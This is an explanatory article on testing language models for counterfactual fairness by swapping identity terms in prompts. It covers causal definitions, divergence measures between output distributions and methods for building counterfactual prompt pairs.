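# Counterfactual fairness of language model outputs when identity terms are changed

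## What is counterfactual fairness, and what does a language model output?

A predictive model is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would keep the same distribution had that person belonged to a different social group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) formulated this condition in *Counterfactual Fairness* for systems that issue one prediction at a time, such as an insurance price or a loan decision. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, which produce text. They usually test it by comparing what the model produces for two prompts that differ only in an identity term, which is a word, name or phrase that states or signals membership of a social group.

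Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, used prompts of this kind about pay. In one prompt, a user says she is female and is applying for a senior specialist position in medicine in Denver, Colorado, and asks what annual base salary to request as an opening offer. The reply must be only a dollar figure. A second prompt replaces "female" with "male", and only that word differs. The two prompts form a counterfactual pair, and each prompt, together with the responses sampled from it, is an arm of the pair. In a number of such comparisons, the models suggested substantially lower figures to the woman. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, found a gap in the same direction in four newer models when only first names and pronouns signaled gender.

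Many readers will take such a gap as a sign of unfairness. Stating exactly what has gone wrong requires defining "the same output" for a system that draws its answers at random, and explaining why fairness would require the same output in both arms.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, the units into which software splits text: whole words, pieces of words, numbers, punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model's neural network computes one real number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

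pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is a setting, the temperature. Suppose that a vocabulary held only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. At 0.5 they would be 0.98 and 0.02, and at 2 they would be 0.73 and 0.27. A low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest token, while a high one spreads it out.

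A language model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a sampler draws one token from the distribution and appends it to the sequence. The model then computes a new distribution from the longer sequence. In the example, after "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end of the response. Models that generate each token conditional on the ones before it are called autoregressive. The prefix is the part of the response that already exists when the model predicts the next token.

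The probability of a whole response is a product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

In the textbook example, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Many systems also remove less likely tokens from each distribution before they sample from it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) explains that top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p.

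A prompt therefore fixes a distribution over responses, and any single response is one draw from it. If one prompt in the salary pair returned $120,000 and the other $115,000, sampling noise alone could explain the difference, so Sorokovikova and colleagues put each version of the question to each model 30 times. The identity term can directly influence every token in the response, since the prompt remains part of the input at each step. It also acts indirectly, because an early token changes the distributions for all later tokens.

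In a forced-choice test, the model must answer with one of a few fixed options, so generation mostly reduces to a single step. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify the sentiment of a sentence by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A language model used this way is a classifier, so a definition of fairness for single predictions applies to it with little change. A free-form answer can have any length and wording, and generating it can take hundreds of steps.

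### The definition for single predictions

In the notation of Kusner and colleagues, A is the protected attribute (race or sex, for instance), X stands for the other observed facts about a person, Y is the outcome of interest and Ŷ is the prediction of it. U stands for background factors that nobody observes. Write Ŷₐ for the prediction that would result if A had the value a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for any observed x and a,

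P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take.

Both sides are conditioned on X = x and A = a, so both concern a person whose actual attribute is a. The left side keeps that value, while the right side changes it to a′, with whatever consequences the change would have had for that same person. A weaker rule would require only that the attribute's average effect across a population be zero. Kusner and colleagues reject this rule because a system could satisfy it while treating half the population unfairly well and the other half unfairly badly.

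Evaluating the right-hand side requires an account of what else would have changed along with A. A structural causal model, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, provides this account. It has three parts: a set U of background variables, a set V of observable variables, and a set F of equations, one for each observable variable, which compute its value from its direct causes and from background factors. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value.

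Given a causal model, the calculation takes three steps. Abduction infers a person's background factors, or a probability distribution over them, from the observed facts about that person. Action replaces the equation for A with the new value a′. Prediction runs the remaining equations with the inferred background factors unchanged and gives the values that X and Ŷ would have had.

### The red-car example

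An insurance example from Kusner and colleagues shows the steps at work, and also why deleting the protected attribute can fail to make a prediction fair. An insurer wants to predict accident rates, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also leads people to prefer red cars, X, but the insurer cannot observe it. Members of a certain racial group, A, are also more likely to drive red cars. They are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In linear form,

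X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

An insurer might drop race from its data and predict accidents from car colour alone, an approach that goes by the name of fairness through unawareness. Ordinary least-squares regression then gives Ŷ = λX, with

λ = βγVar(U) / (α²Var(A) + β²Var(U)).

For example, let α = β = 1 and γ = 2. Let A be +1 for members of the group and −1 for everyone else, in equal numbers, and let U have mean 0 and variance 1. X is then a score for how strongly a driver prefers red, and λ is 1, so the insurer's prediction is X. Consider a member of the group with X = 3. Abduction gives U = 3 − 1 = 2. Action sets A to −1. Prediction gives X = −1 + 2 = 1, so the insurer's estimate falls from 3 to 1. The driver's actual accident score, γU, is 4 in both cases. The insurer never looked at race, but race influences the choice of car, which affects the price.

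Now suppose that the insurer uses race as well as car colour. The regression becomes

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A,

which is 2X − 2A with these numbers. For the driver as she is, the estimate is 6 − 2 = 4. With her race changed it is 2 + 2 = 4. The second term cancels exactly the part of the car preference that race caused, and what remains is γU. In this world the predictor that takes race as an input is counterfactually fair, and the predictor that ignores race is unfair.

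The remedy does not generalise. In another example from the same paper, a university predicts its students' success after graduation, and gender discrimination affects both their grades and that success, so that Y = γU + ηA. A regression on grades and gender then retains a term in A, so the prediction changes when gender does.

Lemma 1 of Kusner and colleagues gives a more dependable way to achieve counterfactual fairness. A predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A in the causal graph, meaning variables that A does not cause directly or indirectly. Intervening on A can change only A and its descendants, so every other variable keeps the same distribution whichever value A takes, and so does any function of those variables. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The regression on car colour and race uses a descendant of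 A, and is fair only because the two effects of race cancel.

Few observed facts about a person are unaffected by race and sex. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem with survey data on 21,790 American law students. They judged that race and sex had affected the students' admission test scores, earlier grades and first-year law school grades, which left no observed feature for a fair predictor to use. They therefore assumed that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, was a common cause of all three, inferred it for each student and used it to predict first-year grades. The root-mean-square error was 0.929, against 0.873 for a model that used every feature, including race and sex. A second predictor, which made stronger assumptions and used the parts of the test scores and earlier grades that race and sex did not explain, had an error of 0.918. Both predictors were modestly less accurate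 than the full model, and their fairness depends on the causal model being right.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not identify the correct set. Later work has found ways to work around this problem without solving it. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) assumes that the true causal model generally cannot be validated, and relies on approximate causal effects instead. It also assumes that language models have learned enough causal knowledge in training to provide these approximations.

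The definition requires the two distributions to be equal, but individual predictions can differ. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version in which Ŷₐ and Ŷₐ′ must be equal with probability 1. They did not adopt it, partly because a predictor with its own independent source of randomness would fail it, even though it is unclear whether such randomness is unfair. This matters for language models that sample their outputs, because sampling is such a source of randomness.

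Chatzi and colleagues show how to compare individual responses. They treat text generation as a structural causal model in which the sampler's random noise is a background variable, then change one word and regenerate the text with the same noise. In one trial, Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, had written a story about a Captain Lyra who reaches a legendary island and loses everyone she loves. When the researchers changed her name to Maeve, the new story followed the old one closely at first, then turned into a reunion with a lost love, a sailor named Eamon. Maeve and Eamon are both Irish names. Since the noise was the same in both runs, the change of name must have altered the next-token distributions.

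### Other fairness criteria

Counterfactual fairness is one of several formal fairness criteria, and the other common ones need no causal model. Demographic parity requires the decision to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For example, a lender would approve the same share of applicants from each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalised odds, which requires the decision to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome. A yes-or-no classifier that meets this criterion has equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Individual fairness, the principle behind *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), requires similar predictions for people who are similar with respect to the task, as measured by a task-specific distance.

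Demographic parity and equalised odds compare groups, and both can hold while individuals fare badly. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Equalised odds rules this out, and it always permits a perfectly accurate predictor. Kusner and colleagues see this as a weakness, because where past discrimination has shaped the recorded outcome, an accurate prediction reproduces it. In their example, heavier policing of some neighbourhoods produces more recorded arrests there, even if residents of all neighbourhoods break the law equally often.

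Hardt and colleagues themselves prove a limit on statistical criteria of this kind. Two situations can have the same joint distribution of outcome, prediction and attribute, but different causal structures that call for different judgements of fairness. No test based on that distribution alone can tell them apart. This is the main argument for a causal definition, but such a definition relies on causal assumptions that nobody can fully check.

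### From people to words

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied a much simpler version of the idea to classifiers that score internet comments for toxicity. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2%. It gave "Some people are Muslim" 46% and "Some people are Christian" 4%. This is probably because words such as "gay" appear relatively often in training comments that human raters labelled toxic, so a classifier trained on those labels can learn to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

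A full application of the 2017 definition would need a causal model of how people come to write comments. Garg and colleagues do without one. They begin with a list of identity terms. For any two terms a and a′ on the list, a substitution function Φ takes a text x and swaps every a for a′ and every a′ for a. If the text contains neither term, the function returns nothing. Applied to all pairs of terms on the list, Φ(x) is the set of all swapped versions of x. A classifier f satisfies counterfactual token fairness, with tolerance ε, if

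|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x).

The two sentences about gay and straight people differ by 0.96, so the baseline classifier fails at any tolerance below that.

This definition no longer involves abduction or structural equations. The swap changes only the identity term, whereas in the insurance example a change of race also changed the car. A rule that priced insurance by car colour alone would pass a swap of the race label, because it does not use the label. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their scope is narrower, since they manipulate terms in a text without trying to alter anyone's identity, but anyone with a word list and access to the classifier can run their test. Whoever runs it chooses the word list, the tolerance, and whether to exclude asymmetric counterfactuals, which are pairs of texts that should receive different outputs.

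The test also detects failures that equalised odds can miss. If two identity terms appear in quite different kinds of comment, a classifier could label every existing comment correctly, and so satisfy equalised odds, yet its scores could change sharply when the terms are swapped, because the swapped comments never occurred in the data. Conversely, Garg and colleagues note that a classifier can give identical scores to both members of every pair and still be wrong far more often on comments that mention one of the groups.

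So far f(x) has been a single number, so two outputs could be compared by subtraction, which doesn't work for free-form answers to the salary question. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, restate the 2017 condition for language models. They require similar conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone in the two arms, but not identical text, since names and pronouns may differ harmlessly. They add that no general formula extracts these features from open-ended text. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) keeps the tolerance ε but applies it to the expected difference between two lists of sampled outputs, which leaves open how to measure that difference.

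## What would it mean for a distribution over tokens to be counterfactually fair?

A language model has several distributions that can be tested for counterfactual fairness, whereas an insurance price has only one. Researchers can change the identity term and compare the probabilities of the next token, whole responses, a feature such as sentiment or tone, or a decision that the response contains. These probabilities can be nearly equal at one level and very different at another.

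### Four conditions

Let x and x′ be the two prompts of a counterfactual pair, and let Y be a response that the model samples. The most detailed condition concerns next-token distributions:

Token level: P(w | x, s) = P(w | x′, s) for every token w and every prefix s.

Both sides use the same prefix s, so only the prompt differs. *COFT* (2026), a method that adjusts a model's output during generation, compares distributions this way. At each step, it runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the identity terms masked, each followed by the same text generated so far.

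The next condition ignores the individual steps and looks at complete responses:

Response level: P(Y = y | x) = P(Y = y | x′) for every complete response y.

Now let h be a function that extracts one feature from a response, such as its sentiment, its tone or the salary it recommends. Let d be a function that returns 1 if the response contains a particular decision, such as approving a loan, and 0 otherwise. The last two conditions are

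Feature level: P(h(Y) = v | x) = P(h(Y) = v | x′) for every value v.

Decision level: P(d(Y) = 1 | x) = P(d(Y) = 1 | x′).

The token-level condition implies the response-level one, because the probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, and these are the same in both arms. The converse also holds. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines the probability of a prefix as the total probability of all complete responses that begin with it. The probability of a next token is a ratio of two such totals, so equal response distributions give equal next-token distributions after every prefix the model can produce. Softmax gives every token some probability, so this covers all prefixes unless top-k or top-p sampling makes some unreachable.

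The response-level condition implies the feature-level one for every feature, because the probability of a feature value is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that have it. The feature-level condition implies the decision-level one only if the decision depends on that feature alone. For example, equal distributions of recommended salary guarantee an equal chance of a recommendation above $115,000, but equal distributions of sentiment do not.

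The converse of each implication is false. Suppose that a model answers a loan application with "Yes", "Sure" or "No", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one arm and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 in the other. The chance of approval is 0.9 in both arms, but the distributions over responses differ.

Checking features one at a time can also miss a difference. Suppose a model approves half the applications in each arm and writes half its replies in a warm tone and half in a curt one. All the warm replies are approvals in one arm and refusals in the other. Tone and approval each have the same distribution in both arms, yet only one group receives curt approvals. Demir and colleagues avoid this problem, at least in principle, by having a single h return everything they want to keep equal, from recommendations to tone.

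In a forced-choice test whose answer is a single token, Yes or No, the four conditions are equivalent, and each requires the probability of Yes to be the same in both arms. Such a test therefore cannot show which conditions a model would meet in a free-form answer.

The stricter conditions also forbid harmless differences. For example, using "she" in one arm and "he" in the other violates the response-level condition. One way to fix this is to compare y in one arm with τ(y) in the other, where τ swaps the gendered or racial words in the response. Demir and colleagues built a rule-based version of τ that turns "she can call her doctor" into "he can call his doctor" but leaves phrases such as "White House" unchanged. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes another problem with strict matching. If a model is pushed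 too hard to treat two prompts alike, it may learn to ignore the identity term and produce text that doesn't fit the context.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Trained models rarely meet any of these conditions exactly, so researchers measure how much the distributions in the two arms differ. Suppose a model answers the salary question with one of two tokens, 120 or 110 (in thousands of dollars). In the male arm, P, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. In the female arm, Q, they are 0.85 and 0.15.

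The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)].

Using natural logarithms, which give a result in nats, the sum here is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.15), or 0.051 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.070, so the measure is asymmetric. It is also unbounded, and is infinite if P can produce a token that has probability zero under Q, which can happen when top-k or top-p sampling removes a token in only one arm.

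The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each arm with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

In the example, M assigns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the JSD is 0.0145 nats. The JSD is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, which is about 0.693 nats, or 1 if the logarithms are to base 2. For small shifts, it is about a quarter of the KL divergence.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

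TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|.

The result here is 0.10. *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018) omits the factor of one half, so its values are twice as large. Total variation is the easiest of these measures to interpret. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it equals the largest possible difference between the two arms in the average of a score that ranges from 0 to 1. A total variation of 0.10 therefore means that the probability of any decision differs by at most 10 percentage points between the arms.

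None of these three measures depends on what the tokens mean, so all three would be unchanged if the lower salary were 60 instead of 110. The Wasserstein-1 distance does depend on the values, because it is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, a probability of 0.10 moves by $10,000, so the distance is $1,000. If the lower salary were 60, it would be $6,000.

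Huang and colleagues use this distance for sentiment scores S between 0 and 1, in the equivalent form

W₁ = average over thresholds c in [0, 1] of |P(S > c | x) − P(S > c | x′)|.

They call a model counterfactually fair for sentiment if the distance stays below a chosen tolerance ε. Because the distance averages over all thresholds, nobody has to decide in advance where "positive" begins. The distance also detects differences that a comparison of means would miss. For example, if a model always recommends $100,000 to one group, and recommends $80,000 or $120,000 to the other with equal probability, the mean is the same for both groups but the Wasserstein-1 distance is $20,000.

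Forced-choice tests often use a cruder measure, the flip rate, which is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the model's answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, object that it discards information. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, "yes" is still the likelier answer, so a flip rate based on the likelier answer misses the shift. They recommend KL divergence or JSD over the answer options, which register every shift.

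Sampler settings also matter. Suppose the model can answer only "yes" or "no", and "yes" has a probability of 0.51 in one arm and 0.49 in the other. At a temperature of 1, the total variation distance between the arms is 0.02. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the more likely token, so the two arms always receive opposite answers.

### From tokens to whole responses

Exact equality of next-token distributions guarantees exact equality of responses, but small differences accumulate. The chain rule for KL divergence gives the amount. Write sₜ for the prefix before token t. Since the probability of a response is a product, the logarithm of the ratio between the arms is a sum:

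ln [P(y | x) / P(y | x′)] = Σₜ ln [P(yₜ | x, sₜ) / P(yₜ | x′, sₜ)].

Now average both sides over responses sampled from x. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two response distributions. On the right, hold a prefix fixed and average its term over the next token. By definition, that average is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. Averaging over prefixes as well gives

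KL between whole responses = E [ Σₜ KL( P(· | x, sₜ) ‖ P(· | x′, sₜ) ) ].

The expectation is over responses from the first arm, and the sum includes the token that ends the response. JSD has no such rule, because per-token values can add up to more than 0.693 nats, the maximum JSD between whole responses.

Suppose that the KL divergence is 0.007 nats at every token. Pinsker's inequality states that

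TV ≤ √(KL / 2),

which limits the total variation at each token to about 0.06. A token with a probability of 0.50 in one arm could have at most about 0.56 in the other, which looks negligible.

Over a response of 400 tokens, however, the sum is 2.8 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit of 1.18, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality,

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)),

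is tighter for divergences above about 1.6 nats. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives both limits for the simplest case, in which the same independent step repeats n times. With 2.8 nats the Bretagnolle-Huber limit is about 0.97, which guarantees almost nothing. A model could approve 95% of applicants in one arm and 5% in the other with a divergence of only 2.65 nats.

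Both inequalities give upper limits, and the actual distance may be much smaller. It can also be large even when no single token stands out. For example, a response might contain 400 independent choices between the same two synonyms, with the first synonym having a probability of 0.50 in one arm and 0.559 in the other. Each choice contributes 0.007 nats. The total variation between the whole responses is then roughly 0.76, so a reader who knew these probabilities could identify the arm from one response about 88% of the time. The difference might still be harmless, since only the choice of synonyms differs. To keep the whole response within the 0.06 limit, the average divergence would have to be 400 times smaller, at 0.0000175 nats per token.

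Nobody can compute the divergence between whole responses exactly, because the sum is over infinitely many possible texts. The usual estimate samples responses from the first arm and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability in the first arm to its probability in the second. Amini and colleagues point out that this estimate is right on average but very noisy, and can be negative even though the true divergence cannot.

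This happens easily in the salary example. Each draw of 120 contributes 0.111, and each draw of 110 contributes −1.10. With ten draws, there is a 40% chance of at least one 110, which is enough to make the estimate negative. Otherwise the estimate is 0.111, about twice the true value. Amini and colleagues propose a remedy based on the chain rule. They sample prefixes as before, but at each one they compute the divergence over the entire vocabulary, not only for the sampled token. They prove that this estimate is also right on average and never has a higher variance than the original. For a one-token answer, it gives the exact figure, 0.051, without sampling.

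### How an average can hide a decisive token

Many researchers report the average divergence per token. This average gives every token equal weight, although a single token may determine the rest of the response.

Suppose that a reply to a loan application starts with "approve" or "decline" and continues with 399 tokens of explanation. In one arm, the first token is "approve" with probability 0.9 and "decline" with probability 0.1. In the other arm, the probabilities are reversed. After the same first token, both arms have identical next-token distributions. The JSD is 0.368 nats at the first token and zero at the other 399, so the average is only 0.0009 nats per token, even though the model approves 90% of applications in one arm and 10% in the other.

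The model that only prefers different synonyms has a JSD of about 0.0017 nats at every token, so this average makes it look nearly twice as unfair as the model that reverses its decisions.

The zeros arise because the token-level comparison uses a shared prefix, so it never compares an explanation that follows "approve" with one that follows "decline", even though the two have little in common. The largest divergence in the response would be more revealing than the average, but it would be just as large where the responses differ only in using "she" or "he", so someone still has to judge which tokens matter.

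Demir and colleagues report a case in which the two kinds of measure disagree. They trained a model to give similar next-token distributions for both versions of a prompt, then asked it about the role of a "male" or "female" change management executive. The JSD for the model's policy (the probabilities it samples from) was 0.00685, but the JSD for its outputs was 0.2645. The answer about the man included a section on why gender does not matter, while the answer about the woman made gender inclusion one of her main duties.

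### From responses to scores

Differences can grow between tokens and responses, but they cannot grow between responses and scores. The data-processing inequality states that for any function g of the response,

D(g(Y) under x ‖ g(Y) under x′) ≤ D(Y under x ‖ Y under x′),

where D can be KL divergence, JSD or total variation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* explains it as the principle that discarding part of an observation cannot increase the divergence. In the loan example with "Yes", "Sure" and "No", the KL divergence between the responses is 0.208 nats. Once a reader sorts them into approvals and refusals, it is zero.

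If the response distributions are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is too. Any score computed from the response alone then has the same distribution in both arms, whether it comes from a sentiment classifier, a word count or a person who reads the response without seeing the prompt. If the distributions are only approximately equal, with a total variation distance of 0.06 between whole responses, the probability of any decision based on the response alone differs by at most 6 percentage points between the arms.

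The same inequality implies that if approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, the total variation distance between the distributions over whole responses is at least 0.10. A test on a single score can therefore show that the response-level condition fails, but not that it holds, because the responses may still differ on other scores.

The guarantee does not hold if the score also depends on the prompt. Demir and colleagues tested a reward model, which rates the quality of a response to a given prompt, on identical responses paired with different prompts. The model rated the response higher with the white prompt in 69% of comparisons with a black prompt, and with the male prompt in 74% of comparisons with a female one. The meaning of a response can also depend on the prompt. "Ask for what people like you usually earn" might be equally likely after both prompts and still amount to different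 advice.

### Comparing individual responses

All four conditions concern probabilities, and one response per arm gives very little information about them. In the salary example, where 120 has a probability of 0.95 in one arm and 0.85 in the other, two independent draws differ 18.5% of the time. If the probability were 0.90 in both arms, they would differ 18% of the time, so one response from each arm could hardly distinguish the unequal model from the equal one. Detecting the gap with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 140 responses per arm. Yang and colleagues measure how much responses to the same prompt vary by sampling from it repeatedly. They argue that the effect of changing an identity term should exceed this variation.

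Another solution, as in the story about Captain Lyra, is to give both arms the same random noise. It relies on a way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick, which Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, apply to text. For each token i in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a number gᵢ from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below g is exp(−exp(−g)). It then chooses the token with the largest sum of logit and noise:

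next token = argmaxᵢ (zᵢ + gᵢ).

At a temperature of 1, this procedure selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is in the noise, so once the noise is fixed, the prompt fully determines the response.

To find the counterfactual for a particular response, a researcher must first recover the noise that produced it, just as the abduction step infers a person's background factors. Chatzi and colleagues do this by storing the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing only the initial seed would not work when generation restarts partway through a response, because the noise would no longer line up with the tokens. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues can also start from text whose noise was not recorded, by sampling from the noise values that would have produced exactly that text.

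In the salary example, the male arm gets 120 when the noise for 120 minus the noise for 110 exceeds −2.94, and the female arm gets 120 when that difference exceeds −1.73. Shared noise therefore produces different answers in 10% of cases, and the woman gets the lower figure in all of them. With independent draws, the answers differ in 18.5% of cases, and the woman gets the higher figure in some of them.

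If the next-token distributions for the original prompt and the prompt with changed identity terms were equal after every prefix, sampling both with the same noise would produce the same response every time. The model would then meet even the stricter rule that Kusner and colleagues did not adopt, which requires the outputs to be equal with probability 1.

Chatzi and colleagues chose this construction partly for its counterfactual stability. Another token can replace the one sampled in the original response only if its probability has risen relative to the original token's. Counterfactual texts therefore tend to stay close to the original until the new identity term shifts these relative probabilities enough to change a token. Top-k and top-p sampling can break this property.

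Shared noise alone does not determine the counterfactual, because samplers with the same probabilities can disagree about individual cases. For example, a sampler could draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then answer 120 to the male prompt if u is below 0.95 and to the female prompt if u is above 0.15. The probabilities are still 0.95 and 0.85, but 20% of the answers differ, and in a quarter of those the woman receives the higher figure. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues obtain a unique counterfactual by assuming that the sampler adds independent noise to the logits. The four conditions don't need this assumption because they depend only on the probabilities.

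## How are identity terms changed in a prompt?

All the measures of distance require a counterfactual pair, which someone has to write. The two prompts should differ only in the identity term and the grammar that must agree with it, because any other difference could be what changes the output. Writing such a pair is easy for "female" and "male" in the salary question but much harder in ordinary prose.

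### Swapping words from a list

The simplest method is to replace each identity term on a list with its counterpart, as Garg and colleagues did for internet comments. English pronouns complicate this because "her" corresponds to "him" in "I gave her the report" but to "his" in "her manager approved it".

The rules that Demir and colleagues use to swap terms in a model's responses deal with this problem, and the same steps would work on a prompt:

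1. Leave protected text alone. This covers quotations, code, web and email addresses, and fixed phrases in which the word does not describe a person, such as "Black Friday" and "white wine".
2. Look up every other word in the list. For gender, the list holds nouns and pronouns such as "mother" and "father" or "she" and "he", plus the titles Mr. and Ms. For race, it holds only "black" and "white".
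3. If a pronoun has two possible counterparts, check the neighbouring words. The rules replace "her" with "him" if a verb like "gave" comes just before it or a word like "tomorrow" comes just after it. Otherwise they use "his".
4. Replace all the terms in one pass and keep the capital letters.

The procedure swaps all the terms in a single pass because replacing them one at a time would turn "men and women" into "women and women", and then into "men and men". The pronoun rules depend only on the surrounding words, so applying the procedure twice restores the original text.

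The rules swap every listed term, whoever it refers to. "His advice to his son was to trust himself" becomes "Her advice to her daughter was to trust herself", which is grammatical but changes the child's gender as well as the parent's. The rules also leave names unchanged, so "Mary said she was ill" would become "Mary said he was ill". A language model could handle such cases, but Demir and colleagues needed to swap terms in every response sampled during training. They judged that a language model would cost too much and might introduce demographic changes of its own.

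### Terms that belong together

Some identity terms need to be changed together with related words. Changing only "Christians" in "Christians go to church" gives "Muslims go to church", which is odd for reasons unrelated to fairness. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, gives the example of a statue of Christ in a church that becomes a statue of Vishnu in a church.

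Lohia's method swaps the listed terms one at a time and in every combination. If each of n terms has one replacement, this gives 2ⁿ − 1 new versions. "She is going to church" becomes "He is going to church", "She is going to temple" and "He is going to temple". "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too" has four terms, so it would have 15 new versions. Lohia separates the two clauses with a dependency parser, software that maps the grammatical relations between words. Varying one clause at a time leaves six versions. A grammar checker and language models then filter out unrealistic sentences.

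Lohia counts a text as a failure if any version changes the classifier's label, so adding versions can only raise the failure rate. The extra failures are also harder to interpret. The version "He is going to temple" changes both gender and religion, so either could explain a different label. Some of Lohia's examples change more than identity. In one, "She is a Christian, who visits Church" becomes "He is an obedient Jew, who visits Synagogue daily". In another, which also replaces influential words with their antonyms, "a polite white man" becomes "a rude black woman", and a classifier might well react to "rude".

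### Rewriting with a language model

Many texts refer to a group indirectly, in ways that no word list covers. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) used LaMDA, a Google language model, to rewrite internet comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The aim was to remove the reference to a group, and the rewrite did not have to name another group. LaMDA could change several linked references consistently. In a comment about Jews for the Preservation of Firearms, for example, it replaced both the organisation's name and its initials with those of the National Rifle Association.

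The researchers compared LaMDA with three other methods on 200 non-toxic comments that mentioned Islam. One method deleted listed words, and another replaced them with Christian equivalents. The third was Polyjuice, an earlier text generator built on GPT-2. Three of the researchers rated the rewrites without knowing which method had produced each one. They counted a rewrite as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same toxicity label and stayed reasonably close to the original meaning.

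| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Word-list substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

The word list did best here, perhaps because so many Islamic terms have a Christian counterpart. On comments about Jewish, transgender and LGBQ+ people, LaMDA and the word list succeeded about equally often, between 35% and 51% of the time. However, the researchers tried the word list on only 20 comments per topic. Substitution often failed on comments about transgender people because it produced phrases such as "cisgender athletes". People normally write "athletes", so the new phrase still brings transgender issues to mind.

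LaMDA's rewrites were freer, which caused different problems. It changed "Some people are born transgender" to "Some people are born left-handed", which is fluent but doesn't name a comparable social group. In a comment about headscarves, it replaced a Muslim woman with a Jewish man in a yarmulke, which changed gender as well as religion.

Demir and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 to find the person whom the prompt is about and replace any mention of race or gender, or insert a short one if there is none. Everything else stays the same apart from grammatical agreement. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks that both prompts sound natural and can be answered, and decides whether they should receive the same answer. This produced 2,582 pairs, 1,636 varying race and 946 varying gender.

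### Deleting or masking the term

Another option is to compare a prompt that contains an identity term with one that doesn't. Deleting the term often damages the text. One comment in the Fryer study complained that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", and deleting those words left three empty pairs of quotation marks. Replacing the term with a mask, such as the placeholder [RACE], keeps the sentence intact, and some methods use masks while the model generates its answer. But people rarely type [RACE] in a prompt, so a model may respond differently simply because the input is unusual.

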